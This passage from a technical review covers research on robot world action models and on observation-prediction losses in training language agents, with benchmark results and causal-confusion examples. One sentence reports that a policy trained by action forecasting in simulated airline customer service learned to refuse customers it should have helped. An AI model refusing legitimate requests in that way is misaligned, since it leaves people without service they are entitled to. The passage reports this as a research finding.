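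The timing of the objectives also mattered on LIBERO-Plus. When Tang and colleagues trained on all four objectives from the start, success was about 77.2%, slightly below cloning alone. When they used cloning and video generation for the first 80% of training and added the two dynamics objectives for the last 20%, success was 83.15%, the best result in this comparison. They argue that a network early in training can reduce the dynamics losses through shortcuts specific to the dataset, such as correlations between particular actions and scene changes. The staged schedule brought no similar improvement on RoboCasa-GR1.

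The results also depended on how the observations were encoded. Tang and colleagues compared eight image encodings, some processing each frame separately and others processing several together. Encoding frames together gave better results on RoboCasa-GR1, while encoding them separately gave better results on LIBERO-Plus. To find out why, they replaced the current or previous frame with an earlier one from the same recording. Policies that encoded frames together lost much more performance. Such encodings apparently capture regularities in how familiar movements unfold, which become misleading when movements unfold differently.

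To check the findings on real recordings, Tang and colleagues used DROID, a large dataset of robot demonstrations, and tested the policies on kinds of tasks left out of training. Adding video generation to behavior cloning reduced the mean squared error of the predicted actions by 9%, from 0.0769 to 0.0697. The share of predicted action values within 0.1 of the demonstrator's rose from 49.9% to 51.8%. No robot carried out these actions. The policies predicted each one from the demonstrator's history, so the test doesn't show how a policy behaves once its own movements affect what it sees.

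### Letting the actions read a future

Yuan and colleagues also built two versions of Fast-WAM that use their predictions when they act. One generates video and actions together, and the other generates the video first and then infers the actions. Both keep the same pretrained generator and, as far as possible, the same training recipe.

| Policy | LIBERO | RoboTwin 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM, no future at deployment | 97.6% | 91.8% |
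| Video and actions together | 98.5% | 90.6% |
| Video first, then actions | 98.0% | 91.3% |

These differences are much smaller than the loss in success from removing video training. Generating the video first also made each decision take 810 milliseconds, compared with 190 for Fast-WAM. Yuan and colleagues concluded that video prediction may help mainly through what the model learns from it during training.

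Gains on some tasks offset losses on others, so the near-equal averages are not evidence that the policies act alike. In RoboTwin's uncluttered scenes, Fast-WAM opened a microwave in 62% of attempts, while the version that generates video and actions together did so in 3%. They pressed a stapler in 90% and 52% of attempts, respectively, and an imagined future also hurt Utility-WAM's performance on that task. The version that reads the future did better at hanging up a mug (71% against 58%) and placing a mouse on a pad (96% against 83%).

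Both benchmarks also resemble the training conditions. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the comparison under less familiar conditions. It used the same video generator and action branch as Fast-WAM, and trained two policies to predict video with the same data and training budget. The policies differed only in whether the actions could attend to the future frames. The paper calls a policy "explicit" if they can and "latent" if they can't.

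| Test | Actions can read the future | Actions can read only the present |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 97.75% | 96.85% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 67.72% | 53.75% |
| LIBERO with 10 demonstrations per task | 96.95% | 88.50% |
| New tasks, with no data on them | 6.25% | 2.10% |
| New tasks, seen only in video | 69.90% | 5.90% |

For the new tasks, they withheld one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, trained on the other three, and repeated this for each group. In the last row, the video branch also trained on recordings of the withheld tasks, without any actions. These recordings improve the video branch of a policy that reads only the present, but the policy can make little use of them because its action branch has never learned which movements go with the new instruction. A policy that reads the future has learned on familiar tasks how to turn a represented future into movements. Once its video branch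 can represent the right future for a new task, its action branch can often produce the movements. The 64-point gap is therefore strong evidence that reading the future lets a policy learn new tasks from video.

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Faster-WAM*, found a similar gap on LIBERO-Plus a month earlier with the same video generator. Their policy that generates video and actions together reached 66.3% success, against 49.1% for Fast-WAM. They then designed a faster policy whose actions can read a representation of the future, and retrained it from scratch without that representation. Success fell from 73.6% to 51.0%, and from 53.8% to 16.3% when the camera moved. They trained all their models with a single seed, so the results don't show how much the gap would vary between runs.

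### Why a future made of noise is enough

In these models, a predicted future starts as random noise in positions reserved for later frames, which can be called future slots. The video branch normally runs ten times, removing some of the noise at each step, while the action branch reads its internal representation. Zhou and colleagues took a trained policy that reads the future and stopped its video branch early, without retraining. After a single run, the slots still held pure noise. Yet on one of LIBERO's task groups, this policy beat the one that reads only the present by:

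- 26 points in altered scenes;
- 8 points with ten demonstrations per task;
- 13 points on new tasks without any data;
- 90 points on new tasks seen only in video.

The other nine runs added at most 1.8 points in any of these tests.

Flow matching helps explain this, since it trains the network to output the direction $x - z$ from noise $z$ to recorded video $x$. When the input is pure noise, it contains no trace of the recorded future. The output with the smallest average squared error is then

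$$u^*(z, h) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid h] - z,$$

where the history $h$ is the current image and the instruction. To produce this output, the network has to estimate the average future before it has removed any noise. In the earlier example of the player and the door, with an open door counted as 1 and a shut door as 0, the average future is 0.69. Further denoising would turn this into a particular picture of an open or shut door. The action branch reads the internal representations from which the network computes its answer, and these can already include where objects are likely to move. Zhou and colleagues describe the benefit as coming from preparing the future rather than generating it.

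Adding extra positions to the network does not have the same effect. Zhou and colleagues replaced the noise with learned vectors or with zeros, while still training the video branch to predict video. Success in altered scenes fell by 28 points with learned vectors and 22 with zeros, and success on new tasks seen only in video fell by about 87 points with either. They attribute the drops to pretraining, which trained the video generator on noisy frames but never on the substitutes.

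Zhou and colleagues then built Simple-WAM, which runs the video branch once on pure noise. During training, its future slots hold pure noise half the time, so it trains more often on the input it will have at deployment. It reached 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus and 73.6% on new tasks seen only in video, scoring higher on both than the policy that denoises its future. Each decision took 75 milliseconds, compared with 287 for that policy and 62 for the one that reads only the present. The researchers suggest that an altered scene can corrupt a generated future but not pure noise.

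The three policies also ran on a real two-armed robot, with thirty attempts per task, and were scored on the share of subgoals they completed. In familiar conditions, their average scores were within 2.3 points of one another. With changed lighting, backgrounds or object positions, Simple-WAM scored 69.2%, the policy that denoises its future 68.3%, and the policy that reads only the present 25.2%. On a new task they had seen only in video, they scored 87.8%, 68.9% and 10.0%, in the same order.

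Noise-filled slots helped much less in another study. In *Foresight Without Seeing*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) retrained Fast-WAM with such slots on Wan2.1, an earlier version of the video generator. Success on LIBERO-Plus rose only from 53.6% to 58.5%. Shrinking the original action branch from 30 layers to one raised it almost as much, to 57.9%. Combining the slots with another training target raised it much further, to 76.7%. That target was a compact description, extracted by a separate model, of how the scene changes as the robot acts. It added only 1.2 points without the slots. Noise-filled slots alone were evidently not enough in this set-up, and the different video generator or training procedure may explain the disagreement with Zhou and colleagues.

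### Corrupting the future and reversing it

Tang and colleagues first compared separately trained policies and found that those with access to a generated future scored about 15 points higher on LIBERO-Plus. They point out that such comparisons can't show whether the future affects the actions at deployment, because the training also differs. They therefore took two trained policies that take a generated future as input and changed only the contents of the future slots, not the current image, while the policies were running.

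Their first change mixed fixed noise into each future slot, at up to half strength, while preserving the slot's overall statistics. Even the highest strength changed the predicted actions by less than 1% and hardly affected success. The second change swapped the two slots, so that the later part of the future came first. At full strength on LIBERO-Plus, this changed the actions by 13% to 14% and lowered success by 24 to 32 points. On RoboCasa-GR1, it changed the actions by just over 2% and lowered success by 6 to 11 points. The future slots therefore influence how these policies act, especially in altered scenes.

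Order matters because the action branch has to produce a sequence of movements. Reaching for a cup and then lifting it requires different commands from lowering it and then letting go, even if both include the same positions. The future slots can show which way the scene is moving without showing the cup's exact texture. Consistent with this, the best design Tang and colleagues compared, which succeeded 79.84% of the time on LIBERO-Plus, generates its future frames in temporal order and uses all of them to predict each action.

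The content of a predicted future may still matter despite this experiment's result. A video generator is trained to recover information from noise, so it should tolerate added noise unusually well. Its training never included swapped slots, so part of the damage from swapping may come from unfamiliarity. A clear video of the wrong event would be a harder test. Many of DreamZero's failures began with a wrong video that the robot then followed, which suggests that such a video could be much more harmful than a noisy one. The safest interpretation is that these policies can do without visual detail but depend on the general course of events.

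### How both results can be right

By November 2026, robot researchers had split over whether policies should keep predicting the future at deployment. *WAMotor* (2026), which presents a method for speeding up world action models, contrasts researchers who follow Fast-WAM in dropping this prediction with those who keep it to handle unfamiliar conditions. Comparing the tests resolves part of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues measured success in distribution, where Zhou and colleagues also found a difference of less than one point. Neither result implies that the policies should do equally well in altered scenes.

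Wang and colleagues explain why Fast-WAM might fall behind there. They trained simple linear models, called probes, to predict upcoming changes in the scene from the video branch's internal representations. The observation loss made these changes easier to predict, especially from the deeper layers. But in those layers, the directions that mattered for actions had become almost separate from the directions that mattered for the future. Erasing the information about the future from what the action branch reads changed Fast-WAM's actions less than starting from different random noise did, so the action branch barely used what the video branch had learned about the future.

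They then added a small module, with 35 million parameters, that collects information from the deeper video layers and passes it to the action branch. Their policy, RelayWAM, has no future slots at deployment. Erasing information about the future now changed its actions considerably. To separate the effect of the module from that of the observation loss, they trained all four combinations and tested them on LIBERO-Plus:

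| | Without observation loss | With observation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original connection to the actions | 46.3% | 51.5% |
| With the added module | 56.4% | 72.0% |

The observation loss added 5.2 points with the original connection between the video and action branches, and 15.6 points with RelayWAM's module. The module added 10.1 points even without the observation loss, so part of RelayWAM's advantage comes from the better connection. On standard LIBERO, the module raised the action-only policy from 81.9% to 96.3%, and the observation loss added less than two points more.

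This supports Yuan and colleagues' view that a policy can benefit from video prediction without generating a future when it acts. It also fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that Fast-WAM misses much of the benefit. Future slots are one way to get predictive information to the actions, and RelayWAM's module is another. So, at least for altered versions of familiar tasks, Zhou and colleagues go too far when they conclude that a policy must model the future at deployment to generalize. Their case remains much stronger for new tasks seen only in video, because Wang and colleagues did not test RelayWAM on them.

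### Open questions about scale and real robots

Nearly all the deployment comparisons use Wan video generators and LIBERO tasks, so their results are not fully independent. Performance also varies widely between base systems. On LIBERO-Plus, the policy that Tang and colleagues trained by behavior cloning alone scored 77.96%, higher than RelayWAM or the policy with a fully denoised future in Zhou and colleagues' study. Changing the architecture could improve a policy more than adding an observation loss.

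Large-scale robot pretraining may matter even more. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison on LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 scored 84.4%, 5 points above Simple-WAM. Huang and colleagues tested five policies on two real tasks with unfamiliar objects. The two VLAs with robot pretraining, π0 and π0.5, succeeded 60% and 45% of the time. Huang and colleagues' own world action model reached 40%, Cosmos Policy 15% and Fast-WAM 10%. Zhou and colleagues say they don't know whether their findings hold for larger models or for models with large-scale robot pretraining.

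Research on larger world action models hasn't answered this question. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, adapted a 16-billion-parameter model to 100 simulated household tasks and came second in a 2026 competition, completing 41.2% of the test episodes. Their system also has a separate estimator of task progress, adapters for particular skills and hand-tuned control rules, and they state that their comparisons don't isolate each component's contribution.

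An experiment to settle the dispute would vary the observation loss and the action branch's access to the future independently, with several training runs for each combination. It would use starting networks with and without robot pretraining, at more than one size, and test the policies on real robots. None of the studies above tests a policy that reads noise-filled future slots but trains on robot data without an observation loss. If such a policy did as well as Simple-WAM, video pretraining and the slots would explain Simple-WAM's performance, and robot training could omit observation prediction.

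The researchers would also need to replace the predicted future with equally clear alternatives while keeping the current image and instruction the same. They could supply the future that a successful attempt produced, and then one from a different task. If the actions followed the supplied future in both cases, its content would matter, and the tolerance for noise would show only that the network can extract that content despite the noise. If the actions hardly changed, the slots would be helping in some way that doesn't depend on which future they contain.

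## What predicting observations changes in language agents, before and during reinforcement learning

The observation loss is simpler to test in language agents than in robots, because it requires only a change to the loss mask, with no video generator or future slots.

### Why training usually masks the terminal's output

Developers typically fine-tune a language agent on recorded trajectories, which is behavior cloning, and then apply reinforcement learning. In both stages the loss usually covers only the agent's own tokens, but for different reasons.

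In reinforcement learning, the mask follows from the objective. Only the policy's factors in a trajectory's probability depend on the network's weights, so the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big],$$

which has no term for the terminal's responses. The agent doesn't choose what the terminal prints, so there is nothing in the output to reinforce.

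That justification doesn't apply to supervised training. The usual reasoning there is that a deployed agent never writes terminal output, so it doesn't need to learn how, and the mask also avoids giving it practice at inventing tool output. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues trace the convention through several agent-training pipelines from 2023 and 2024 and say that researchers have rarely tested it.

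### One change to the mask

In their own test, they trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B for one pass over 50,000 terminal trajectories (0.71 billion tokens) generated by DeepSeek-V3.2. One version of each model learned to predict only the actions. The other, which they call ActObs, learned to predict both actions and observations, with equal weight on each token. Both versions then went through 135 steps of the same reinforcement learning on 2,392 other tasks.

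The reinforcement learning method was GRPO. If attempt $i$ in a group of attempts at the same task earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

The advantage sets the direction and strength of the update to the attempt's action tokens, and GRPO limits how much a single update can change the policy. If 2 of 16 attempts succeed, the advantage is 2.65 for each success and −0.38 for each failure.

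The results use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts solves a task. For a task with $c$ successes in $n$ attempts, the estimate is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Zhang and colleagues ran 16 attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a difficult command-line benchmark, and averaged the pass@k scores across tasks. A task with two successes in 16 attempts has a pass@1 of 12.5%, a pass@4 of 45% and a pass@16 of 100%.

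| Version | 4B, pass@1 | 4B, pass@16 | 8B, pass@1 | 8B, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-only, after supervised training | 4.5% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 24.7% |
| Joint, after supervised training | 4.4% | 18.0% | 7.9% | 22.5% |
| Action-only, after reinforcement learning | 5.6% | 18.0% | 12.3% | 23.6% |
| Joint, after reinforcement learning | 7.2% | 19.1% | 11.0% | 27.0% |

For the 4B model, reinforcement learning raised the joint version's pass@1 by more than twice as much as the action-only version's. For the 8B model, it raised both by 3.1 points, so the joint version's lower pass@1 dates from supervised training. However, the 8B joint version's pass@16 rose by 4.5 points, while the action-only version's fell slightly.

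With 16 attempts per task, pass@16 is the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once. After reinforcement learning, the 8B joint version solved 24 tasks and the action-only version solved 21, while the 4B versions solved 17 and 16. The 8B joint version solved five tasks that the action-only version never solved, and failed two that the action-only version solved.

The 4B gap at one attempt is nearly three times its standard error, and the 8B gap at sixteen attempts is about twice its standard error. However, Zhang and colleagues calculated these standard errors by resampling attempts at a fixed set of tasks, so the errors don't include how much the scores would change with different tasks or a second training run.

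Their strongest result comes from a different benchmark, 225 code-editing tasks in six programming languages. Neither stage of training included such tasks. Before reinforcement learning, the 4B joint version solved 1.0% of them in one attempt and the action-only version 1.4%. Afterward, the joint version solved 13.9% and the action-only version 9.7%. At 8B, the joint version led by 1.5 points after reinforcement learning, which is close to the noise.

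Reinforcement learning changed the agents' behavior far more than the mask did. Each 8B version exactly repeated a command more than 45 times in an average attempt before reinforcement learning, and about once afterward. After this training, the joint agent succeeded less often than the action-only agent (156 times versus 175) but on more tasks (24 versus 21). It also varied its opening commands more and issued about 11 fewer commands per attempt, spread over more turns. Language model judges found about the same number of distinct strategies per solved task for both agents, so the joint agent's extra variety did not give it more ways to solve any one task.

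### How the mask could affect later training

Reinforcement learning in this experiment had no observation loss, so learning to predict observations could affect it only through the weights produced by supervised training. At the start of supervised training, the gradients for actions and observations pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.83. Within 20 of the 781 steps they were orthogonal, as Tang and colleagues found in robot policies. From then on, learning the actions did not help the model predict observations. By the end, the action-only model predicted terminal output worse than the original model had before any agent training. The joint model predicted it better, including error messages and other variable text as well as the fixed header that begins every screen.

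Zhang and colleagues connect this to entropy, the spread of the policy's action probabilities. After reinforcement learning, the 8B joint policy had an average entropy of 0.779 on its own attempts, compared with 0.716 for the action-only policy. Their entropy was about the same on a command's first tokens, but the joint policy's was higher later in the command, where the options and file paths usually are. In one task, the agent had to start a virtual machine that needed more memory than the default. The joint policy tried 128, 512 and then 1,024 megabytes in a successful attempt. None of the lower-entropy policies' attempts included that sequence.

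The joint policy also changed least during reinforcement learning, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its action probabilities before and after. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on commands that have already been rewarded. A policy that changes less keeps more alternatives for later attempts, which would explain why the 8B joint version gained more at higher values of $k$.

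Entropy can't be the whole explanation. When Zhang and colleagues raised the action-only policy's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the joint policy's, its scores changed by at most 0.7 points and it solved no additional tasks. Policies that also had an observation loss during reinforcement learning ended with even higher entropy, but none matched the joint policy's 24 solved tasks.

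The timing of the observation loss mattered. Training on observations for one pass and then on actions for another gave the model the same amount of observation prediction, but after reinforcement learning it solved only 21 tasks at 8B and 15 at 4B. Using the observation loss for only the first 100 supervised steps gave a pass@8 of 19.1% at 8B, compared with 23.6% when it was used throughout. As the loss weight $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 0.05, 0.25 and 1, pass@8 after reinforcement learning rose from 21.0% to 21.3%, 22.5% and 23.6%, while pass@1 fell from 12.3% to about 11%. Neighboring values are within each other's error bars, but the steady trend makes it less likely that the 8B trade-off is an accident of one training run.

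It is less clear whether the model has to learn the real consequences of its commands. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each observation with one from another trajectory, pass@1 after supervised training fell from 7.9% to 3.7%. When they used unrelated server logs instead, it stayed at 7.9%. A plausible reason is that mismatched observations teach the model false consequences, while unrelated logs are easy to distinguish from real output. They don't report results for either version after reinforcement learning, which is where the joint model's advantage appears, so these controls don't rule out that predicting other text would have produced the same advantage.

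### Predicting the terminal during reinforcement learning

Shrivastava and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, had added the observation loss to the second stage four months earlier. Their ECHO objective is

$$L = L_{\text{GRPO}} - \frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{O}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{O}'} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, $\mathcal{O}$ contains all observation positions and $\mathcal{O}'$ leaves out automatic warnings about malformed commands, which the model memorized within about 60 steps. Even a group of attempts that all fail, from which GRPO learns nothing, shows what each command did. And because the policy chose those commands itself, they carry no hidden knowledge of a demonstrator's, which is what misleads a model in self-delusion.

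The observation loss worked at weights from 0.01 to 0.05, but at 0.1 the policy stalled or got worse. At 0.2, training could collapse into attempts whose output was easy to predict but useless, which raises the question of whether an observation loss rewards predictable behavior.

Shrivastava and colleagues trained three starting models with $\lambda = 0.05$ for 500 steps on 8,770 tasks. They tested each model on 100 held-out tasks of the same kind and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where it made five attempts per task.

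| Starting model | Held-out tasks, GRPO → ECHO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 pass@1, GRPO → ECHO | Successes in 445 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9% → 63.7% | 2.7% → 5.2% | 12 → 23 |
| Qwen3-8B, after about 15,000 expert demonstrations | 63.5% → 73.1% | 7.6% → 7.9% | 34 → 35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3% → 65.0% | 5.2% → 10.8% | 23 → 48 |

All three models clearly improved on the familiar kind of task. On Terminal-Bench, the observation loss roughly doubled the success rate of the two models that had seen no demonstrations, which for the 8B model meant 11 more successes. The model that had seen demonstrations gained one success, and its pass@3 fell slightly.

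Observation prediction could partly replace those demonstrations. The 8B model trained with the observation loss but without demonstrations scored 63.7% on the held-out tasks, matching the 63.5% of the model trained on demonstrations and then with ordinary GRPO. It also closed half the gap on Terminal-Bench. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a model can learn how a terminal responds from its own attempts, while demonstrations also teach strategy, such as which command to try first and when to stop.

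They also tested how well each model predicted the terminal's output in trajectories from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Ordinary GRPO made the agents much more successful but barely changed their prediction loss. With the observation loss added, the 8B model's prediction loss fell from 0.29 to 0.07 per token on familiar tasks and from 0.46 to 0.32 on one unfamiliar set.

They also tested training without a reward, continuing from their best 8B model for up to 100 steps with only the observation loss on the model's own attempts. After they discarded attempts with malformed commands, success rose by 10.0 points on a set of Python tasks and by 5.2 points on a set of general terminal tasks, but fell by 3.9 points on a third set. These are the best results along each run, so they somewhat overstate the gains. Still, no action token contributed to the loss, so predicting observations must have changed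 which actions the policy chose. But when Zhang and colleagues followed action-only training with supervised training on observations alone, the resulting agent solved no tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also ran ECHO from their own starting models, but the doubling did not recur. For the 8B action-only model, adding the observation loss to reinforcement learning lowered pass@1 from 12.3% to 9.6% and raised pass@16 from 23.6% to 25.8%. For the 4B model, the difference in pass@1 was 0.3 points. These models had already learned from 50,000 trajectories, so the result is consistent with the small Terminal-Bench gain that Shrivastava and colleagues saw after training on demonstrations. The benefits of predicting observations before and during reinforcement learning also do not simply add up. On the code-editing tasks, when reinforcement learning included an observation loss, the joint starting model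 scored lower than the action-only one in three of four comparisons.

### When the whole observation is a poor target

Web pages contain product codes, advertisements and other text that a model can't predict and an agent doesn't need. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the training signal from the usual loss comes from such tokens. If the model assigns probability $p$ to the recorded token, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to that token's score has size $1-p$. For a random code with $p = 0.01$, this is 0.99, close to the maximum. They replace the loss with $1-p$, whose gradient has size $p(1-p)$, or about 0.01 for the same code. They also ignore tokens that already have a probability above 0.2, and use only the three-quarters of steps at which the policy was least certain of its action.

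They tested this on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and WebShop, a simulated online store, with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. These are averages over three training runs:

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| With the selective observation loss | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| Same, with the usual loss on each token | 68.5% | 57.2% |
| Selective loss, shuffled observations | 72.2% | 61.2% |
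| Selective loss, random tokens as targets | 69.8% | 60.8% |

The last two rows are a control that the ActObs experiment lacks. Predicting the wrong observations or random text during reinforcement learning gave almost none of the benefit, so the gain depended on pairing each action with its real result.

The third row is weaker evidence against ECHO than it looks. Lu and colleagues give the observation loss more weight the worse a group of attempts does, up to 1 when every attempt fails. Shrivastava and colleagues used a weight of 0.05 and saw training collapse at 0.2. The usual loss may have failed here because its weight was too high. If so, the selective loss mainly makes a high weight safe.

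In *Model What Matters*, Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions with a search engine. They used a version of ECHO at a low weight, 0.02, and still got uneven results. With Qwen3-1.7B, the observation loss lowered the average score on questions that require several searches from 18.9% to 17.7%. Most of that drop comes from five fewer correct answers on a 125-question test that counts for a quarter of the average. With Qwen3-8B, the same loss raised the average from 35.8% to 38.2%. On both kinds of question, average scores fell only in models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, while the models with 3, 7 and 8 billion all improved.

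Their alternative selects parts of each observation. It splits a search result into sentences and calculates how probable the agent's actual next response would be if the agent had seen only that one sentence. The model then learns to predict only the sentences that score well above average. This raised the 1.7B model's score on the harder questions to 22.1% and the 8B model's to 40.5%, and it beat both GRPO and ECHO in every reported average. Ran and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence can correlate with the next response without having caused it.

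Filtering observations doesn't always help. When Zhang and colleagues removed repeated lines and command echoes from the terminal output before supervised training, pass@1 was 7.2%, compared with 7.9% with the complete output. A terminal's output is usually a more direct result of the command than a web page is of a click, so there may be less to gain from filtering it.

### Predicting something other than the next observation

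In implicit world modeling, a related method from *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), the agent tries additional actions at states in expert recordings, learns to predict the results, and only then learns the expert's actions. The method adds data as well as a prediction target, so it does not cleanly test the observation loss. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared it over three training runs with a baseline that skipped the prediction stage. At 1.5 billion parameters, predicting observations first lowered ALFWorld success after imitation from 12.0% to 3.1%. After reinforcement learning, however, it led to higher success than the baseline, 76.8% against 74.0%. On WebShop the final gap was wider, at 67.2% against 59.4%.

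Cai and colleagues did better with a different target. Before acting, the agent writes out its beliefs about the environment and what is still unknown. A larger model then writes answers based on recorded transitions, and the agent trains on those answers. The agent reached 83.1% on ALFWorld and 73.4% on WebShop. The advantage remained when the 7-billion-parameter agent wrote the answers itself, so it doesn't depend on a stronger model's knowledge.

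The prediction target can even be the agent's own actions. In *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a policy during GRPO to forecast its next three actions, using only successful attempts. With a 7-billion-parameter model, WebShop success was 64.5% under GRPO, 71.5% under their run of ECHO and 77.0% with action forecasting. On a set of simulated science experiments, ECHO raised the success rate but lowered the average score from 52.8 to 44.8, while action forecasting slightly improved the score. A policy can therefore learn more from each attempt with an action-only method than with an observation loss, at least on these tasks. One weakness of action forecasting is that it trains the policy to copy whatever succeeded. In simulated airline customer service, most early successes came from refusing a request, and the policy learned to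 refuse customers it should have helped, so its success rate fell from 26.2% to 16.2%.

In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the agent does write out a prediction when it acts. The paper uses puzzles with text grids unfamiliar to language models, such as Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on Sokoban from 16.3% to 25.6% but lowered its pass@8 from 47.3% to 34.0%. This narrowing is sharper than what Zhang and colleagues saw in their 8B action-only model.

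Their remedy adds the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets to the grid. Before reinforcement learning, it also trains the model to describe the current state and predict the next one as part of its reasoning, with the true states filled in. The full method reached a success rate of 59.8% with one attempt and 69.5% with eight. Coordinates alone reached 52.7% and 53.9%, so on Sokoban the prediction training mainly improved success over eight attempts. On FrozenLake, a puzzle about crossing ice without falling through holes, it also produced most of the gain with one attempt. Rewarding accurate predictions during reinforcement learning worked less well than training on them beforehand. The loss still masks the environment's own messages, so the experiment supports learning about dynamics but doesn't test the usual practice of masking those messages.

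### How far the results agree

Zhang and colleagues and Cai and colleagues, using different tasks and training methods, both found that predicting observations improved policies only after reinforcement learning. Before that, it appeared to have no effect or to do harm. These results are consistent with Yu's theorem, which covers policies only up to the end of imitation.

During reinforcement learning, the observation loss seems to help most where rewards are scarce. In the most extreme case, Lu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WebShop. The model almost never succeeded under GRPO, ending at 4.0%, but reached 62.2% with their selective loss. By contrast, models that had already learned from many terminal demonstrations gained little or nothing on Terminal-Bench. Since many developers start from demonstrations, the doubled scores in the ECHO experiments probably overstate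 what those developers would gain.

The failures cluster in small models and at high loss weights, which suggests that the two losses compete for capacity. If so, larger models might benefit more. Shrivastava and colleagues' largest model did gain the most on Terminal-Bench, but it had only 14 billion parameters, and none of these studies trained a larger one. The terminal results also lack error bars for variation between training runs, and the studies that averaged three runs used simpler environments.

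The least secure finding is that predicting observations specifically broadens the range of tasks an agent can solve. On Terminal-Bench, this finding depends on three tasks for the 8B model and one for the 4B model. In the ECHO experiments, the 14B model gained 5.6 points with one attempt and 5.6 with five, so predicting observations made that model more reliable as well as broadening the range of tasks it could solve.

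## Whether predicting observations cures causal confusion

Some imitators fail because they rely on the wrong part of their observations. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings of a person. Its camera shows both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can fit most of the recordings by braking when the light is on. When it drives on its own, it fails to start braking, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. A network that can't see the dashboard drives better, because it has to learn to brake in response to pedestrians instead.

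This error is causal confusion, in which the imitator relies on an input that correlates with the demonstrator's action but doesn't cause it. It differs from self-delusion, which requires the demonstrator to know something that the imitator can't see. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) similarly distinguishes visible "nuisance variables" from hidden confounders.

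De Haan and colleagues tested the idea by adding a shortcut to three Atari games and two simulated control tasks. In the Atari games, they printed a number on every frame to show the player's previous action. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations with and without the number. In Pong, the networks trained with the number predicted the demonstrator's actions better on held-out recordings but scored lower when they played. In Pong and both control tasks, networks with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them.

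### Copying the previous action

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue that many cases of causal confusion come from policies copying the previous action. They call this the copycat problem and expect it when a demonstrator's actions change slowly and the network can infer the previous action from its input. In driving, two successive camera frames may be enough, since they show how the car just moved. In the related inertia problem, a driving policy that receives the car's speed as input learns that a stopped car stays stopped.

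Suppose a driver chooses at each step to drive on or brake, and repeats the previous action in 95% of steps. In 1,000 steps the driver changes action about 50 times, about 25 of them to start braking. A policy that always copies the previous action is right about 950 times but wrong at every change. In a moving car it never brakes, so it will hit a pedestrian who steps into the road.

The training loss does little to discourage this. A policy that gives the previous action a probability of 0.95 has a loss of

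$$-0.95\log_2 0.95 - 0.05\log_2 0.05 = 0.29 \text{ bits per step},$$

compared with 1 bit for guessing at even odds. Everything the camera shows about pedestrians can therefore reduce the loss by at most another 0.29 bits. *APT* (2026) derives a similar bound for robots that ignore their instructions: if the image almost reveals the task, ignoring the instruction barely raises the loss.

Wen and colleagues looked for copying in six simulated robots by training a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. The imitators' actions were easier to predict than the expert's for all six robots. For a one-legged hopping robot, the network's error on the imitator's actions was about an eighth of its error on the expert's. The more predictable an imitator's actions were relative to the expert's, the less reward it tended to earn. Some imitators controlling a running robot never started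 to move.

### What predicting the next frame could add

The action loss does little to encourage a network to detect the pedestrian, but a loss on the next frame strongly encourages it, because the pedestrian will appear in that frame and a network that fails to detect them will predict it badly. Xu and colleagues expect joint training to preserve this kind of information, including how an action changes the scene.

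The driver example shows how much a better view of the pedestrian could help. Suppose the network reads each image as "pedestrian" or "clear", and this reading agrees with the driver's choice to brake or drive on 90% of the time. The car has been driving, and the reading is now "pedestrian". The probability that the driver in the recordings brakes is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} = 0.32.$$

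A policy that weighs both clues correctly and always takes the most likely action will therefore drive on. If predicting frames makes the reading 98% reliable, the probability that braking is correct rises to 0.72 and the policy brakes. It switches to braking once the reading is more reliable than copying, which is 95% reliable.

By Yu's theorem, this benefit would disappear with enough data and capacity.

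Better action prediction alone doesn't show that predicting observations cures causal confusion. *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?* (2026) reports that learning to predict video from noise-free actions substantially improves a policy's action predictions. But the networks given the number in Pong also predicted actions better, and they played worse.

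### Why a policy might keep copying

An observation loss gives the network more reason to represent the pedestrian, but training still rewards copying the previous action. The network can use the pedestrian to predict the frame while still basing its next action on the previous one. In the earlier tests on Fast-WAM, the action branch similarly made little use of what the video branch had learned about the future.

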